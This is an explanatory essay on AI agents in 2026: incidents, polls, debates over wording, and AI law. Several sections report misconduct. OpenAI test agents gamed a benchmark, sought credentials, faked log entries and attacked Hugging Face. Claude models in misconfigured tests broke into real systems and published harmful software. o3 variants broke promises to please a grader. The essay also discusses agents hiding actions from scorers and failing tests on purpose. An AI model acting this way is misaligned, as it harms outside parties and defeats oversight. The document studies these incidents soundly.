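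*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them in October and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that this average covers very different results for different kinds of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

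In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do some well-defined work that would take a researcher several days. But in the report behind that announcement, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

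These are a company's estimates of its own product, and its researchers chose which tasks to give it. But like METR's results, they show that agents can often pursue a goal through an afternoon's work, and that they fail too often for anyone to rely on them to do so.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

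For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had not built either model to misbehave.

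The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to pass the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents could produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. The agents spent days trying to get past such a scorer, but OpenAI was not using one.

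METR had an AI system classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking the scorer's code or information about it, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, most of the agents had gone from trying to pass a test to seeking general-purpose access, which is a real example of instrumental goals.

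The agents also coordinated on a large scale, sending over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Some agents ran experiments to help the group, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task. The agents developed rules for pausing and vetoing risky actions, which sometimes worked, but in one case an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. The planning was ambitious, but much of it was poor. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

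The agents aimed most of their concealment at the scorer they expected. At least a fifth of them showed interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. As far as METR could tell, these entries were all small tests. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and the clearest examples were harmful files with misleading descriptions, which could have deceived staff at Hugging Face.

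The agents often recognised that they were doing something out of bounds. One acknowledged this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

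Human mistakes made the incident possible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents communicated through a shared software store that did not separate its users. They had already misused it in June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, switched to a fresh copy of the store and restarted the tests on 7 July. The new message board appeared the next day.

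The findings about motive need some caution because they come largely from chains of thought, which can leave out what drove a decision. The agents' actions do support them, since much of the group's work outside the attack also consisted of experiments on the scoring process. A bigger weakness is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

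### Claude models on the real internet

On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their chains of thought that they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's stated beliefs. It also added a fourth incident.

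Each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. As in the freight example, the model alternated between reasoning and acting, with no human turns in between. The instructions said there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environments, leaving them connected to the internet. The instructions also didn't say which systems were part of the exercise.

The models behaved differently:

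- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Along the way it looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address.
- An internal research model broke into third parties' systems but stopped once it realised that they were real.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target.
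- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

To find out what had driven the first three, Anthropic restarted the models partway through their runs and changed the evidence they saw. When it gave Opus 4.7 clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. When it gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

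Anthropic concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and were reckless, in that they tended to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide anything and no goals beyond the assigned task.

That last finding limits how far the incidents support Carlsmith's argument. Mythos 5 sought money and accounts as steps towards a goal, as the argument predicts, but its testers had set that goal. Nothing suggests that keeping those resources afterwards was also a goal. Anthropic investigated its own models, and METR has since agreed to examine the incidents independently.

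### Working for the grader

OpenAI's agents spent much of their effort on what a scorer would accept. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can give a model a general tendency to do this. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output.

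Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore made the grader's rewards conflict with the developer's wishes. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training. They trained one on invented documents which said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents which said the reverse. They used training documents instead of the simpler method of putting the claims in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

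Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The version from late in training could be very honest or very dishonest, depending on what the grader appeared to favor. The researchers found a similar but less uniform trend in 14 programming tests, where the conflict was over harmless choices such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and developers, the models' preferences changed little during training. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to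 any instruction in the documents.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results do not show how often the released o3 would break a promise. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying between settings, and a model may show it in tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. Still, the experiment shows how a planner could acquire the wrong objective without anyone intending it, a step that Carlsmith's argument depends on.

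### The case that AI is normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the broadest opposing view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations adapt slowly. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, and argue that familiar methods such as audits, limits on access and fail-safes can control that power. They doubt that a company would trust a system with important work before it had proved reliable in less important work. They also reject the idea that developers can make a model safe in isolation, since the same action may be harmless in one setting and damaging in another.

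Several commentators explained the 2026 incidents similarly. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports the view that neither company's models would have broken into anything without prompting. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about an attacker, and he draws the same lesson from the Anthropic cases.

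The findings strongly support the point about containment. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. At OpenAI, the agents could not have worked together without the shared store. Ordinary security also helped to end the attack. Hugging Face revoked the agents' access on 13 July, and some of those still running treated this as a technical fault and waited. But most of the agents had stopped by then, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI also reports that agents compromised more of its own systems after that date.

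The explanation from instructions is weaker. The testers told all these models to hack something, but OpenAI's agents also had instructions to use only the specified flaw. They attacked Hugging Face even though many wrote that it was outside their task. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 better, since its instructions set no boundary and it became more cautious when it saw signs that it lacked permission. It does not fit Mythos 5 well, since that model mostly continued as the evidence of real harm grew.

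A faulty set-up also can't explain why models behave differently when the set-up is the same. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two versions of o3 also behaved differently on identical tasks. Differences between the models themselves, produced by training, affected their behaviour.

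Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and say that it supports their advice to limit what agents can reach, and that nothing in the incidents resembles a bid for lasting power. But the incidents weaken their expectation that systems will prove themselves in low-stakes settings first, because these were tests that still harmed outside companies, and Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. Such checks would be even less informative for a reward-seeking model, which could behave well for as long as it believed that a grader was rewarding good behaviour.

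## What the public believes AI systems do, and how wording matters

Most people know AI from a chat window, and few have read a transcript of an agent at work. In August 2025, the think tank Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what happens when someone types a question into an AI chat window. The education researcher Punya Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, calculated these results from the full data.

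| What the AI does with a question | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes it to a person in the background, who writes the answer | 6% |

Mishra counts "guesses what words should come next" as correct, so 72% of people got it wrong. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

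The approved answer is true of a reasoning model but leaves out the written steps, searches and code that may come before the reply. Someone who chose it might still expect a chatbot to fail at any problem whose solution isn't already online, but the best models can now solve some such problems. The four shares add up to 100%, so people apparently couldn't answer that a chatbot works through a problem in steps.

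Some of the wrong answers are also partly true. A language model has no table of exact answers, but many chatbots now search the web, and people who have seen one list its sources may have been thinking of that. When the pollsters asked how AI learns to write, 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text, while 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The second answer is wrong about pretraining, but people did write many of the sample answers used in post-training.

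It might be more useful to ask people what a chatbot is likely to do, since they can use one sensibly without knowing what a token is, but not without knowing that it may invent a source. Only 51% of respondents knew that AI "hallucination" means making things up, and 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind.

### Use, trust and worry

Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of American adults who have heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026. Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*, which covers the same research, reports that half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in the summer of 2024, and that a quarter use them daily.

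Estimates of AI use depend on what people count as AI. In a February 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans said they had used AI. In another survey, YouGov gave examples that included voice assistants, and the figure was 81%. The surveys differed in other ways too, but some people probably use AI without calling it that.

There seems to be no comparable figure for agents. YouGov asked how much people would let a shopping agent spend without their final approval, but people can answer that without having used one. So it is unclear how many people have seen AI do more than chat.

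In September 2025, Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* found that 37% of respondents thought their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% thought it does not, and 16% were unsure. Only 353 people answered, so each figure could be off by about seven percentage points. Some who said yes may have meant only that the assistant keeps working towards a goal.

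In Pew's 2026 survey, 40% of Americans expected AI to be bad for society and 16% expected it to be good, TechSpot reports. The Next Web (2026) adds that 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Expectations varied by use. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% expected AI to benefit medical research, but only 17% expected it to benefit mental health.

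Some of these answers reflect politics more than beliefs about AI. Good Morning America compares Pew's results from 2024, under a Democratic president, with those from 2026, under a Republican one. The share of Democrats who doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%.

Mishra suspects that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers will trust it too much. The polls do not show whether this is true. Many people evidently think chatbots look up answers in a database and distrust AI anyway, since 58% told YouGov that they trust AI little or not at all. But people may distrust AI in general and still accept a particular answer. In a January 2025 survey of 500 language model users by Imagining the Digital Future (2025), 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on a model's information.

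### The public's metaphors

Polls with fixed answers can miss how people picture AI. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like…" and collected nearly 12,000 usable replies between May 2023 and August 2024. The replies ranged from a friend to a library, which is the comparison some scholars prefer.

The researchers scored how human each metaphor was by using a language model to compare the probability of "he" or "she" with that of "it". For example, "he is a teacher" is much more likely than "it is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like. Human-likeness rose by 34% over the period, and a similar measure of warmth rose by 41%.

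The metaphors and their scores together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. People who compared it to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. But this doesn't show that metaphors affect trust, because someone who already distrusts AI companies may well compare AI to a thief.

Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which the metaphor used for crime changed people's views. People who read about crime as a "virus" infecting a city were more likely to support rehabilitation, and those who read about it as a "beast" were more likely to support punishment. If descriptions of AI worked the same way, the choice between "parrot" and "planner" could affect policy.

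### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested the effect of descriptions directly. They randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The videos had the same introduction, conclusion and explanation of how language models learn, but the remaining part presented the models as machines with a certain mechanism, tools for certain tasks, or companions with intentions. The companion video drew on Dennett's intentional stance, and the other two drew on his other ways of explaining a system.

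Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired. The companion group's ratings averaged 5.00 for cognitive capacities and 2.15 for emotional ones, compared with 4.47 and 1.62 in the other groups. The machine and tool videos made no clear difference to these ratings. Although the companion group saw the models as more like minds, it trusted their output less (4.31) than the tool group did (4.77).

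Nine months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a practical test. Participants answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For instance, one response said first that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal, then that scuba diving there is completely banned.

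People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen, and agreed with it slightly more often when it was wrong. The video mattered only when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched the machine video agreed 57% of the time, compared with an average of 62% across all groups. This is modest evidence that a mechanical description makes people more alert to visible faults, but it did not help them spot wrong answers that were consistent.

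### Human-like words without a new message

The companion video presented language models as possible social partners, so it changed the message as well as the wording. Two other studies were designed to change only the wording.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people pairs of invented products, such as two personal assistants, and asked which they would trust more. In each pair, only one description used human-like language. People chose the product described that way 51% of the time when they imagined using it themselves, which is not reliably different from half.

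In the first round, people seemed to prefer descriptions with words such as "know" and "decide", choosing them 56.5% of the time. When the second round used these words for different products, the preference disappeared (49.8%). The products from the first round kept some of their advantage when described in other human-like terms, so the effect probably depended on the type of product. One of the researchers, Emily Bender, is a prominent critic of human-like language about AI, so the result is unlikely to reflect a wish to defend such language.

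*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring perceived risk. Its 815 participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Other participants read articles with similar differences in wording about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films.

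The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did.

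With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures, weakly favoured an effect on how people expected AI to compare with human teachers, and was inconclusive on the remaining five. Those five included loss of control and how much responsibility people assigned to the user and to the AI, so the study does not rule out an effect on the questions that matter most here.

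Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Their view of its effect on society became clearly more negative, with a Bayes factor of over 147,000 in favour of a change. They also became less confident in safety testing, though this result is less certain because the questions about testing changed between the two surveys. Even these articles had no clear effect on beliefs about losing control.

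Hou and colleagues conclude that people respond more to what a text claims than to whether its language is human-like. Calling an AI a "reasoning and planning system" rather than a "chatbot" makes a claim about what it can do, so people might respond to that label even if they ignore the difference between "thinks" and "processes".

No experiment appears to have compared those two descriptions, and none of the experiments on AI wording described here measured support for a policy. A good test would give all participants the same facts about an agent, vary only the term used for it, and ask what the agent would do next and what limits it should have. Researchers could then check participants' predictions against the agent's behaviour to see whether a description makes people more accurate as well as more worried.

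The closest evidence comes from showing people a model's reasoning. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with advice from an AI. They had one relevant piece of information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its advice, 81.3% when they also saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw long reasoning. The reasoning made people more willing to follow the advice, even though they had good reason to rely on their own knowledge.

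An increase of four percentage points is small but concerning, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Reasoning text can also change a chatbot's apparent personality. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who asked a chatbot for help found it warm when its visible "thinking" was emotionally supportive, and competent when the thinking emphasised expertise. It seemed less interested in them when it showed no thinking.

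### The charge of "AI denialism"

Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, wrote the Big Think essay that called the parrot view out of date. In an earlier essay, Rosenberg argued that many people are in denial about AI, and that their denial will leave society less prepared for AI agents that assist, teach and influence people every day.

The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, describes three claims made by people in denial about AI: that it is incompetent, that it is only a stochastic parrot, and that it will have little economic effect. His best argument, which addresses the second claim, is that if a chatbot can do in moments what took skilled people weeks, it will change the world however it does it. Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, adds that many sceptics seem to have tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never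 looked again.

Bender, who co-wrote the octopus and parrot papers, rejects the label "denialist". In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), she argues that it makes critics look frightened or ill-informed when they are refusing to accept the industry's terms and want to discuss working conditions, data centres and the use of artists' work. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) objects that Rosenberg confuses denialism, which means rejecting established facts, with denial as a reaction to unwelcome news. It also complains that he names none of the people he accuses.

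These objections to the label are fair. Mounk's third kind of denial concerns a forecast, and people can doubt that AI will soon transform the economy without denying any established fact. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect large changes that take decades. Rosenberg is also wrong that the Othello network learned from text describing the rules, since it was trained only on lists of moves.

The critics' reply does not address what AI systems can do. Bender says that whether AI is "a thing" is the wrong conversation, but what a system can do affects the subjects she wants to discuss, including whether an employer can replace a worker with it. Someone who says in late 2026 that language models can only repeat memorised text is wrong, whatever their motives.

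The surveys partly support Rosenberg and Mounk. In the Searchlight data, 66% of people chose the database or the script, and so seem to think the answer exists before anyone asks the question. That view underestimates current models even more than "guessing the next words" does. But it hasn't made the public complacent, since far more Americans expect harm from AI than expect benefit.

People may be worried about the wrong things. Someone who fears for their job may never have considered that an agent could look for login credentials because its task requires them. The polls do not show whether people who hold the dismissive view worry less than others, but researchers could check this in Searchlight's full published dataset, which also covers attitudes to AI.

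Even an accurate view of AI may not lead people to prepare for it. Mounk is convinced that AI matters more than most people think, but admits he finds it hard to act on that belief.

### The case against human-like words

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, warns of the opposite mistake. Its article *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) argues that people should stop describing generative AI as if it learns, thinks or decides. It says that such words lead users to treat the software's output as advice from someone with empathy and a sense of responsibility, and that they make the software seem responsible for harm, which draws attention away from the company that built it.

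Their best examples involve chatbots that appear to explain themselves. After the social network X briefly suspended Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, it gave inconsistent explanations to users who asked why. Musk then wrote that Grok did not know. A mother also asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong in conversations during which her son became delusional, and it produced a long reply saying it had failed him. Neither chatbot gave a reliable account of what had happened, and words like "admitted" would wrongly suggest that it did. Claude's mistaken account of how it adds numbers is a similar case.

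The experiments give less support to the claim that human-like descriptions mislead users. Inie and colleagues found no general increase in trust, and the companion video did not make people rely more on Theta. But people became more willing to follow advice when they saw the AI's reasoning, so the way a product presents its output may matter more than the verbs journalists use. None of these studies followed people for months or looked at lonely or unwell users like those in EPIC's most serious cases.

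The claim about responsibility also has mixed support. Hou and colleagues asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. Human-like wording did not noticeably change how much responsibility people assigned to the developer. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people held developers responsible even when they saw the AI as a main cause. Adding a developer to the story reduced blame on the user and left blame on the AI largely unchanged.

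*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes an experiment in which accounts of moral violations by AI led people to see more wrongdoing by the AI, but not by the organisation, programmers or users behind it. It also cites a survey in which people expected developers to pay more than users for harm that machines caused. The public may therefore blame the AI morally and still expect its developer to pay. EPIC's worry may apply more to companies' public statements than to what people conclude from them.

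By the end of 2026, AI agents had completed many research tasks without help and had broken into outside companies' systems. This made one part of EPIC's January 2026 essay out of date, where Williams and Tobin-Miyaji wrote that the evidence did not support the idea of AI acting as "agents" in a meaningful way.

Denying that ability could also weaken EPIC's own case. A company is easier to blame for harm it should have foreseen, and it can foresee more harm if it accepts that its product may look for other routes when the instructed one fails. If the product only strings likely words together, a break-in seems unforeseeable.

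### Two sentences rewritten

Writers can describe what a system does without making it sound like a person. EPIC suggests replacing "The chatbot changed its mind" with "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs". That works for a chatbot that contradicts itself, but "produced outputs" would poorly describe an agent that books a truck. The table compares two sentences that make a system sound human with versions that understate what it does and versions that state the ability.

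| Implies a person | Hides the ability | States the ability |
|---|---|---|
| The AI realised its truck was full and decided to save the day. | The chatbot generated text about trucks. | When the site reported that the Thursday truck was full, the agent booked the Wednesday one, which met the deadline and the budget. |
| Claude went rogue and attacked outside computers. | A text predictor produced a harmful output. | In an Anthropic security test that was connected to the internet by mistake, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, and 15 outside systems installed it. |

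The first rewritten sentence still shows that the agent changed its action to suit the goal, which is evidence of planning, but it doesn't attribute feelings about the customer to the agent. The second identifies whose test it was, which "went rogue" leaves out, and what the model did, which "harmful output" leaves out. Both use ordinary verbs, such as "booked" and "published", for actions that other people can check.

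Writers can use words such as "reasoning" and "planning" if they explain what the words refer to. Reporting how many planning problems a model solved, and whether the names in them were disguised, shows readers what "planning" means and how often the model failed at it. "Agentic" is harder to defend. An essay in Wisdom of Crowds suggests "autonomous" instead, because these systems can carry out steps without supervision towards a goal that people set. People usually do set the overall task, but OpenAI's agents also adopted intermediate goals that nobody had given them, such as getting hold of the scorer's code. A careful writer would say which goals came from the user and which the system added.

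## How laws and policies classify AI systems

A legal duty applies only to systems that fit the statute's definition, so legislators have to word that definition carefully. California and the European Union, which have some of the most detailed AI laws, base their rules on whether a system holds human-like conversations, how much computation went into training it, or what people use it for, rather than on whether it reasons or plans.

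### Conversation, power and use

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it is AI. The operator must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

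These duties make sense whether or not a chatbot can plan, since it can harm a lonely teenager either way. The law exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service or their own operations, so it doesn't cover an agent that books trucks for a freight company, however well the agent plans. It may cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, because some people use it for companionship, but the duties would mostly concern what the assistant tells them rather than what it does with its tools.

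California's SB 53, which took effect on the same day, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. The catastrophes it covers include a model evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if this contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The law therefore classifies models by the amount of computation used in training, but some of the risks these developers must plan for involve a model acting as an agent.

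Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market to document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The Act's other rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and marking exams. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these rules to December 2027 for such listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Melanie Mitchell observed that people who see AI as a tool tend to favour regulating its uses, and the high-risk rules are the clearest example of that approach.

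The table shows how the four sets of rules apply to the freight agent and to the agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests in July 2026.

| Rules | Freight agent | OpenAI's test agents |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (conversation) | outside, because a business uses it for its own operations | outside, because they were not companions for anyone |
| SB 53 (powerful models) | duties fall on the model's developer if the model is above the threshold | covers internal use if the model is above the threshold |
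| EU general-purpose models | duties fall on the model's provider | can cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public, but mostly not the unreleased research model |
| EU high-risk uses | outside if it only books trucks, but inside if it assigns work to drivers according to their behaviour | outside, because this was testing and not a listed use |

SB 53 fits OpenAI's agents best, but it is unclear whether even that law would have required OpenAI to report the attack. Most incidents developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But the agents mostly tried to hide their actions from an automated scorer rather than from people.

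The high-risk rules have a different weakness because they depend on a system's intended purpose. If a company puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, the Act can make that company responsible as the provider. This works when a person chooses the use. But suppose a manager asks an agent to fill a vacancy by Friday, and the agent scores the applicants as a step towards that without being told to. The agent is then doing what the rules on hiring systems are meant to control, even though nobody set it up as a hiring system.

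### Why reasoning models strain the thresholds

The thresholds apply to the amount of computation used in training. A common estimate for pretraining is 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold and about a tenth of California's.

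Running the finished model costs about 2 × *N* operations per token, because each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. (This leaves out some extra work when the text is long.)

| Tokens written for one answer | Operations for the answer | Training total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 100,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 × 10²⁴ |

The second answer takes 100 times as much computation, and a reasoning model may solve a problem it would have failed with the shorter answer. The total training computation is the same in both cases, so the model's legal category is also the same.

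The training that turns a text predictor into a reasoning model can also take little computation. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train the base model for R1-Zero, and the reinforcement learning that greatly improved its maths added less than 4%. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula above. R1 therefore roughly matched o1 on the AIME with about a third of the computation that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker had already made the general criticism that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

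There are still good reasons to keep the thresholds. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute thresholds work well as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate the computation before training begins, when there is no model to test, and small companies can easily tell that they are exempt. A threshold based on test scores would depend on who ran the test and how hard they tried, and a developer might have an incentive to get a low score.

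The EU and California laws take into account some of the problems with classifying models by training compute. Both count reinforcement learning and other later training towards the compute total. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk after considering, among other things, its test results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions each year from 2027.

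Yue and colleagues found that base models already have most of the reasoning ability seen after later training, which gives some further support to counting pretraining. But an agent's usefulness and danger both depend heavily on its reliability, which later training improves even though it uses less compute than pretraining.

A threshold on computation during use would be harder to apply. The user often decides how long a model works, and can split a long job into short ones. A single answer also uses far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, which the model in the table would reach only after writing 50 trillion tokens.

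The US government has tried sorting models by ability instead. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to models before release. The order also calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency will use it to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, and developers can ask in advance whether a model is likely to qualify.

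This would catch a small model that is good at hacking, which a computation threshold would miss. But outsiders can't check a secret test, and a model that is dangerous for some other reason could pass unnoticed.

### Making planning the legal trigger

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 policy article in Science, proposes regulating "long-term planning agents". It defines these as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Its five authors include Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

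Cohen and colleagues reason much like Carlsmith, but with reward as the goal. They argue that a very capable planner would have an incentive to stop people from withholding its reward. They would therefore forbid developers to build such agents above a certain level of capability and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Less capable planners would remain legal.

They propose a ban because they doubt that safety tests would work on the agents that worry them. A capable planner might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, and the reward-seeking experiment with o3 supports this concern. A test realistic enough to fool the planner might have to give it a real chance to escape control. But Anthropic reproduced the reckless behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 in a simulation, so tests can still reveal some dangerous tendencies in current models.

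It would also be hard to establish that a system fits the definition:

- The word "designed" suits a program built as a planner, but some planning emerges in language models without anyone having designed it.
- The definition gives no number of hours or days for a "long" time horizon. An agent with until Friday to deliver a package might or might not qualify.
- A regulator would need to know that the system prefers plans because of where they lead. Behaviour alone may not show this, and researchers looking inside networks have so far traced plans for a rhyme or a few words of code.
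- A customer can turn a model into an agent, so the developer may never have built the agent that the law forbids.

METR's time horizons might serve as a rough substitute. Legislators could restrict models that complete tasks above a certain length, but METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A time horizon also measures what an agent can finish, so it is weak evidence of which goals the agent would pursue over a longer period, and a model might fail the tasks on purpose.

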